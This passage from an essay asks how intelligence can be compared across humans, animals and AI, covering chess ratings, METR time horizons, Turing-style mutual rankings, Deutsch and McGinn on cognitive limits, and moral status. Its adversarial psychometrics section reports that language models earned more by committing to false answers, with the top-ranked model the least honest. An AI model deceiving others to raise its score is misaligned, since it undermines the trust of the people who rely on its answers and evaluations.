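| Strong club player | 1800 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Champion | 2882 | 99.9994% | 50% |

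The club player's rating is roughly halfway between the beginner's and the champion's. But the club player beats the beginner almost as often as the champion does, and does hardly any better than the beginner against the champion.

Alexander ran into the same difficulty with the encephalization quotient. He gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, compared with three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units, compared with 2). The quotient doesn't measure intelligence on an interval scale, so the distances aren't comparable.

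### Measuring AI by the length of human tasks

Another unit is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and measures each task's length by the average time of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to an AI system several times each, then fits a curve that predicts success from task length. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the system usually finishes much faster.

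Success on tasks of a given length is also uneven. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

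At that pace, the human range in software might look narrow. Some people claim that programmers differ in productivity by a factor of ten, although others dispute this. If METR had timed programmers who took ten times as long, every horizon would be ten times as long, a difference of 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress. In chess, computers took half a century to cross the human range. But METR's averages include only people who finished the task, so they leave out anyone who could never do it. People may differ much less in how fast they work than in what they can do at all.

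The highest horizons are also the least certain. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced that January take people eight hours or more. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore have a true horizon anywhere from about 6 to 16 hours.

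In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

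Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work than its benchmark results suggest.

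People fail at long tasks too, so an AI system's horizon alone does not show whether it performs better or worse than they do. Suppose people complete 40% of 16-hour tasks and an AI system completes 50%. The system's horizon is 16 hours, and the people's is shorter. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* recommends comparing success rates this way, and estimates from METR's data on people that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives these data little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish the longer tasks, so some of their failures may have happened only because they gave up.

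## How a much more capable mind might rank humans

METR and the chess federations compare minds on tests that people designed and know how to score. A mind far above ours might compare minds in its own way. Yudkowsky writes in his essay on Read the Sequences that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that "our descendants may not see much of a difference either". The chimpanzee would be judging minds above its own, while our descendants would be judging minds below theirs, so evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

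### Weaker and stronger judges

A judge weaker than its subjects may not know what to ask them. A chimpanzee cannot ask either man to explain gravity, and both men could open any puzzle box that a chimpanzee finds hard, so both would get full marks on every test the chimpanzee could set.

But a weak judge can often recognise success without knowing how to achieve it. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell which of two grandmasters is better by watching them play each other a hundred times. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a long time by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 1,009 and 1,013 are right. When astronomers photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found that the sun bent starlight about as much as Einstein had predicted, people who couldn't follow his theory could see that his prediction was right. The chimpanzee fails as a judge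 because it understands neither the theory nor the prediction.

A stronger judge can fail to tell people apart if its tests are too hard. If chess ratings for people and programs were comparable, Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect about 2 points from 100 games against the best program of 2020, and a beginner would expect about 1 point from 8 million games. After 100 games, their scores would look almost the same.

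The program can compare them better by looking at their moves. In 2011 the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated players' ratings from their moves alone, using a strong program to work out how much worse each move was than the best one available. This method would rate Carlsen far above the beginner even if both lost every game. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues could tell abler tamarins from less able ones, though imperfectly, by giving them tasks that suited tamarins. So a stronger judge can still detect differences between weaker minds, but not if it tests them only at its own level.

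12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes that an artificial superintelligence should test humans, and that to qualify as one, a system should, among other things, be able to write questions that even human experts can't answer. Such a test might rank its writer above humans, but it couldn't rank humans against each other, because they would all fail.

Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that our descendants would see the difference clearly but think it small. A laboratory balance can show that one grain of rice is heavier than another, although both weigh almost nothing compared with a sack of rice. This is a more plausible reading of his prediction, but whether the difference is small depends on the unit, just as the width of the human range does.

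A much more intelligent judge could measure each person's memory, reasoning and social skill more accurately than we can, but its intelligence wouldn't settle how much each one should count. It might also measure some abilities poorly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to us, and don't think such failures would show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A mind could therefore be far better at physics than any physicist and still be a poor judge of which of two nurses is better at calming a frightened child.

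### The Turing ordering

If humans can't write or mark the tests, perhaps minds can rank one another. In *What is Intelligence?*, a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's MIT laboratory, Mitropolsky (2026) bases such a ranking on Alan Turing's imitation game. In Turing's version, a machine passes if people who exchange messages with it can't tell it from a person. Mitropolsky lets any kind of agent take the place of the people.

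Suppose we want to know whether agent A is at least as intelligent as agent B. One copy of B acts as the judge. The experimenter tells the judge that it will talk to either another copy of B or A, with equal probability. If the partner is A, the experimenter tells A to pretend to be B. The judge asks whatever it likes and then guesses which partner it had. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the judge beats that by no more than a small margin ε, A counts as at least as intelligent as B.

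The roles then reverse, and a copy of A judges while B pretends to be A. If A can pass for B but B can't pass for A, A is strictly more intelligent. An adult who has spent a lot of time with five-year-olds might fool a five-year-old over text messages, but no five-year-old could pass for an adult for long. The definition rests on the idea that if A can produce everything B can, as far as B can tell, then A must be able to do whatever B can do.

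Mitropolsky argues that this test, unlike benchmarks whose answers models can memorise, would improve as people wrote about it, because models would learn to ask harder questions and imitate one another better.

He also says that any two agents are comparable, but his definition gives a partial order at best. If A speaks only French and B speaks only Japanese, neither can pass for the other, so neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal.

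To be any kind of order, the ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a slightly different experiment, in which the judge can also consult a fresh copy of itself. The proof also covers only agents that sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and whose imitations don't depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

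The proof starts with B judging A. At some point B asks its partner to imitate C. A's imitation has to look the same to B as B's own would, or B would catch A. It also has to look the same to C, because if C could tell the two imitations apart, B could ask a copy of itself to play C, show it the conversation and catch A. Since C can't tell B's imitation from the real thing, it can't tell A's from the real thing either. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the proof treats some things an agent could do as things it will do often enough to matter. The margins can also add up. If ε is 5 percentage points, C might be right 55% of the time about B and 60% of the time about A, which would be too often for A to rank at least as high as C.

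A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on how well B judges. If B excels at mathematics but always guesses at random about its partner, it will be right half the time, so every agent, even one that only repeats a single word, will count as at least as intelligent as B. A can also fail because it has never met B and doesn't know its habits, which is a lack of information more than a lack of intelligence. Mitropolsky suggests letting the imitator talk to a separate copy of the judge beforehand. In March 2026 he was preparing to test leading AI systems against one another and had no results to report.

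To rank above another mind in the Turing ordering, a mind must hold a conversation that the other can't tell from one with a copy of itself. A mind that ranked above both Einstein and the village idiot would therefore have to know how they differ, because if it gave both men the same conversation, at least one of them would notice that he wasn't talking to a copy of himself. This conflicts with the idea that a higher mind couldn't tell them apart, but not with the idea that it would think the difference unimportant.

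### Adversarial psychometrics

In adversarial psychometrics, a method proposed in 2026, the contestants write the test questions. In each round, every contestant takes one turn as the proposer, while several of the others act as solvers. The proposer writes a question with two possible answers, A and B, and secretly commits to one of them. Each solver then gives a probability that the committed answer is A. The method needs no judge to check the answer.

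Solvers lose points according to the squared error of their probabilities, so confident mistakes cost the most. The proposer gains points according to how widely the solvers' probabilities vary. Here are three questions with four solvers:

| Question | Probabilities for A | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone knows the answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |
| Nobody can know the answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
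| Some know and some don't | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.12 |

Only the last question earns the proposer any points. "Am I thinking of an odd number?" earns none, as long as the solvers are sensible enough to answer 0.5. A good proposer therefore has to understand the other contestants well enough to find questions that divide them. A contestant's final score combines its results as proposer and as solver.

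The researchers tried this with 11 language models, in 10 games of 20 rounds each. The ranking correlated closely (0.94) with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini came last, partly because it was often confident and wrong. Its average loss was 0.388, while a solver that answered 0.5 every time would have averaged 0.25.

The agreement with ordinary benchmarks is encouraging, but the method is meant for minds that ordinary benchmarks can't rank, and nobody has tested it on them. The method also rewards lying. A proposer may commit to a false answer, and then solvers who know the truth lose points while those who see through the trick gain. False commitments earned proposers 2.4 times as much as honest ones, and the top-ranked model, GPT-5.5, was the least honest proposer. The score combines knowledge, skill at predicting others and willingness to deceive, in no fixed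 proportion. To save money, the researchers also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and two models that did badly improved when allowed more.

If a superintelligence played this game against humans, it would have good reason to look for questions on which humans differ, because only those are rewarded. It would therefore make quite fine distinctions between people. But the same players might rank differently depending on whether its questions were about geometry, gossip or its own honesty.

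### A difference of degree or of kind

Mutual tests can show that one mind beats another, but not whether it is superior in degree or in kind. A person who thought a thousand times faster than we do and forgot nothing would be above us in degree, whereas a mind that understood things no human could ever understand, however long we studied, would be above us in kind.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind can be superior to ours in kind, only in speed and memory, and that technology can give us more of both. He takes thinking to be a form of computation, and a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. People can follow any set of instructions one step at a time, and can add to their memory with paper or machines. Deutsch also calls people "universal explainers", meaning that we can explain anything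 that has an explanation. In his view, claiming that part of the world can be explained, but not by us, is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

In one version of the argument, from debates about AI, an ordinary person is closer to the best possible finite mind than to a honeybee. One objection is that an ant's nervous system might also be able to work as a general-purpose computer, and this doesn't make ants our equals. Defenders reply that nobody can teach an ant to carry out arbitrary instructions, whereas people can learn to do it and also invented the idea. On this view, the move to language and symbols was the one great jump, and there is no further jump to make.

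The argument is much stronger for following instructions than for understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book, without understanding a word of the conversation. Searle was arguing about whether computers can think, but his example also shows that a person could carry out every step of a superior mind's reasoning without understanding it. Mathematicians have proved that general-purpose computers can imitate one another, but nobody has proved that a person who can explain some things can explain everything, and Deutsch's argument depends on that claim.

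It is also unclear which people are universal explainers. If universality is all or nothing, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack it, there must be a sharp boundary among humans. A small gain in ability that took a person across it would make an unlimited difference to what they could understand, and any further gain would only save time. If universality comes in degrees, some mind might have more of it than we do. A defender of Deutsch could accept the sharp boundary and put it very low, at the ability to use language creatively.

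Limits of time and memory alone can put something out of reach. In 2016 three computer scientists used a computer to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, so at six characters to a word, reading the proof would take nearly 5,000 lifetimes. People understand what it proves and why the method is sound, but nobody has followed the proof itself. A mind that could hold all of it at once might see a pattern in it that no one else ever will. Writing things down doesn't remove this limit, because it increases how much we can store but not how much we can think about at once.

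However, speed may help less than it seems to. If solving a problem requires checking every possible sequence of steps, with ten options at each step, a mind a million times faster than ours can look only six steps further ahead. Such problems limit every finite mind, so a superintelligence might solve the problems we find hard much faster but still be unable to solve many that are impossible for us. How far it could get would depend on how often shortcuts exist.

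The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the kind of mind we have prevents us from ever understanding some things. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp ideas that rats can't, and humans can grasp ideas that monkeys can't. McGinn sees no reason for the series to end with an animal that can grasp everything. His main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us our own consciousness but not the brain, and the senses show us the brain but not consciousness, so he thinks neither can give us the concept that would connect the two.

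Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, while we clearly understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. This weakens the comparison with monkeys but doesn't refute McGinn, because people can understand a question they can't answer. A child can understand the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but no mathematician has answered it yet. There may also be questions we can't even ask, and we would have no way of listing them.

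Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers the possibility that AI will surpass us, but not by much. He finds it implausible that humans are already near a peak of intelligence, since our species appeared so recently. He gives more weight to the idea that language and culture let us keep learning, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that we can eventually understand everything important. He suggests quantum physics as evidence of a limit, because a century after its discovery we still have little intuitive understanding of it. This evidence is weak, since physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions and may lack an intuitive picture of it only because people have no everyday experience with electrons.

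Another proposal adds a level to the way psychologists describe thought. First-order cognition deals with the world. Second-order cognition, or metacognition, monitors and directs it, as when someone notices that she doesn't know the way and looks for a map. A superintelligence would have third-order cognition, which would monitor and direct human metacognition in ways that people couldn't follow. In this proposal, all human thinking about thinking is second-order, even when people reflect on their own metacognition.

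It suggests testing whether the higher mind can predict the lower one's thoughts more accurately than anything at the lower level could with the same resources. The resources must be equal because more data and faster calculation can improve predictions without a higher kind of thought, which is how weather programs predict storms better than people do. If the advantage disappears when data, time and memory are equal, the gap was one of degree. An advantage that remains might still come from a better method that people could learn, so the test alone can't establish a difference in kind.

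As Conitzer points out, we can't describe an option that no human could have thought of, so we can't give an example to settle whether such options exist. Everything we have understood so far fits Deutsch's view that humans can understand anything that can be understood, but it also fits the view that we have noticed only the things we can understand.

### How language models place people

Language models are the only non-human minds we can currently ask for an opinion of humans. Researchers have studied the models' predictions of how people will behave, which is more informative than asking the models whether people are clever.

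Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50, so a player who expected this would pick 33. A player who expected the others to pick 33 would pick 22, and one who expected 22 would pick 15. Continuing this reasoning forever leads to 0, which is the right choice if all players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too. Human players most often pick numbers between about 22 and 33.

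Kim told 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description, for 4,200 trials in total. Twenty-one models changed their guesses depending on the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs or AIs like themselves. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no clear distinction or gave odd results. GPT-3.5, for example, typically guessed 50 against every opponent.

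Kim calls the 21 models self-aware and says they rank themselves first, other AIs second and humans last. The evidence that they rank humans last is good, at least for this game. Guessing 20 makes sense for a player who expects an average of 30, which is a fair forecast of how people play. The forecast may come from descriptions of the game in the training data and need not reflect a general opinion of human reason.

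The evidence that models place themselves above other AIs is much weaker. Twelve of the 21 models had a median guess of 0 both against other AIs and against AIs like themselves, so any difference shows up only in their averages. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.1 against other AIs and 0.9 against AIs like itself. Most of the remaining models had lower medians against AIs like themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's median, for example, was 15 against other AIs and 10 against AIs like itself. But across all 21 models, this drop in the median averaged only about 1 point, compared with about 16 points between humans and other AIs. A model might also guess lower against AIs like itself because it is more certain how they will play, not because it thinks they are more rational. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the exact wording, and that a model already guessing 0 against other AIs can't guess lower to show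 a higher opinion of itself.

The models that guessed 0 also overestimated other AIs. All 28 models' mean guesses against other AIs averaged 8.6, and two-thirds of that is 5.8, so a guess of 5 or 6 would have beaten 0 in a game among these models.

Human players also distinguish between opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people pick lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. In the paper's own experiment with language models as opponents, the people who changed their play were disproportionately those who reasoned well about strategy. If people and models both expect models to play this game more rationally, Kim's ranking looks less like self-flattery.

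*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) found that models can also overestimate how rational people are. The researchers used records of people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. A typical problem might offer $4 for certain or an even chance of $10. The second option is worth $5 on average, but a cautious person may well prefer the $4. The researchers asked five language models to predict what people would choose.

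When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the option worth more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, so GPT-4o was predicting the choices of someone much more calculating than the people in the data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's real choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor the rule well.

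Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices. It predicted that the monkey would choose less rationally than a person. But its predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.63 with real people's choices, while its predictions for men and women of various ages reached only 0.53 to 0.55. GPT-4o ranked humans and monkeys in the right order but overestimated how rational humans are.

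People make this mistake about each other too. In another experiment, participants ranked 47 choices, such as taking one sweet over two others, by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings fitted the assumption that the chooser was almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate our rationality because they learn from edited books and articles, which contain fewer mistakes than people make in life. They didn't ask people to predict the same gambles as the models, so their results can't show whether models overestimate human rationality more than people do.

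The two results are compatible, because a model can rate people as less rational than AIs and still overestimate how rational they are. But both studies compare people as a group with a rule or with AIs, so they don't test whether a model would rank Einstein far above the village idiot. They also measure what models learned from human writing, whereas a superintelligence could study human behaviour directly and reject what we wrote about ourselves. Even a perfect forecast of how people gamble would not determine how much gambling should count in an overall ranking.

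### Rank and moral standing

Many people worry more about what a more capable mind would think it was allowed to do to us than about being ranked below it. A being's moral status makes its interests count and limits what others may do to it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status rises with mental ability.

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that a being with more developed mental capacities has a higher moral status, and that the same benefit or harm counts for more when it happens to such a being. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pig has a status of 0.2, a person 1 and a higher mind 5. If a doctor can spare either the person 3 units of pain or the higher mind 1 unit, this graded view favours sparing the higher mind, because its 1 unit counts as 5 and the person's 3 units count as only 3. Kagan doesn't want anyone to rank individual people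 like this, and for practical purposes he prefers a few broad levels of status.

On the threshold view in Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the doctor should help the person. Buchanan holds that all persons have equal moral status, where a person is roughly a being that can respond to reasons and hold others to account. Having more of this ability doesn't make anyone more of a person, just as a point near the centre of a circle isn't more inside it than a point near the edge. Humans would keep their full status no matter how many cleverer minds existed. Buchanan still worries that enhanced people might wrongly treat others as inferiors.

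In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Jeff McMahan raises a problem for the view that our mental capacities give us a higher status than animals. He considers beings whose capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of animals. If the first gap makes it permissible to sacrifice an animal to save a person, the second might make it permissible to sacrifice a person to save one of these beings. A threshold stops the argument only if there is no further threshold above it. Many people already accept two, one for beings that can feel and another for persons, and to an animal that could understand the second, it might seem to be placed where it suits humans.

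Buchanan's best answer is that his threshold marks a relationship as well as a quantity. Two beings who can make agreements, give reasons and blame each other for breaking promises can treat each other as equals in those respects, even if one thinks much faster. We would still have this relationship with a higher mind as long as it could talk to us. Anyone defending a higher status for such a mind would have to name a capacity that matters morally in some new way, and better arithmetic doesn't seem to be one. But if McGinn is right about closure, our inability to name such a capacity is weak evidence that there isn't one.

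Kagan's view requires numbers that can multiply gains and losses, which means something like a ratio scale of status. None of the proposed scales of intelligence has a convincing claim to be one. Buchanan's view requires only a way to tell whether a mind has certain abilities. Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration requires even less, since it gives equal pains the same weight whoever feels them. However low a more capable mind ranked us, it would not discount our suffering if it accepted this principle.

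### Pigs and ants

People often ask what would happen if a superintelligence treated us the way we treat pigs. We slaughter more than a billion pigs a year, and those who defend this often mention that pigs are less intelligent than we are. The comparison is a fair warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. It also shows that how we treat animals doesn't depend only on how we rank their intelligence. Many people who eat pigs would be horrified to eat a dog, but few of them have checked which animal is more intelligent. They know dogs as companions and pigs as food, and would probably feel the same if pigs did better on every test.

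The analogy is a weaker guide to what a superintelligence should do. People, unlike pigs, can object to their treatment in words, keep a promise and argue about moral status. A superintelligence wouldn't need to eat us, though it might want our land or electricity. If our treatment of pigs is wrong, it doesn't justify a superintelligence treating us the same way.

Most people give ants very little moral consideration mainly because they doubt that ants feel much, and only slightly, if at all, because ants reason poorly. The existence of a superintelligence wouldn't make a burn hurt a person any less, so even if it were as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants, that wouldn't by itself put us in the ants' moral position.

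Conitzer uses ants for a different purpose and sets moral status aside. He writes a series of short memoirs by imagined humans who have somehow come to serve ants' interests as ants understand them. In one, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside ant colonies. In another, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans understand the disease but may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away and never use an antifungal drug.

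In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The ants understand none of this. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different from real ants.

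These humans do consider the ants' interests, so the stories separate consideration from understanding. A mind that gave our interests full weight could still serve us badly if it had to make choices that our concepts don't fit. Conitzer admits that the analogy fails in places, since humans and ants both evolved, while we make AI ourselves. He also notes that many of the memoirs depend on the ants being unable to understand what is happening. If Deutsch is right, people could, with enough time and help, learn what the options were and tell the council what they wanted. But if McGinn is right about even a few important choices, the council, however much it cared about us, would have to guess what we wanted.
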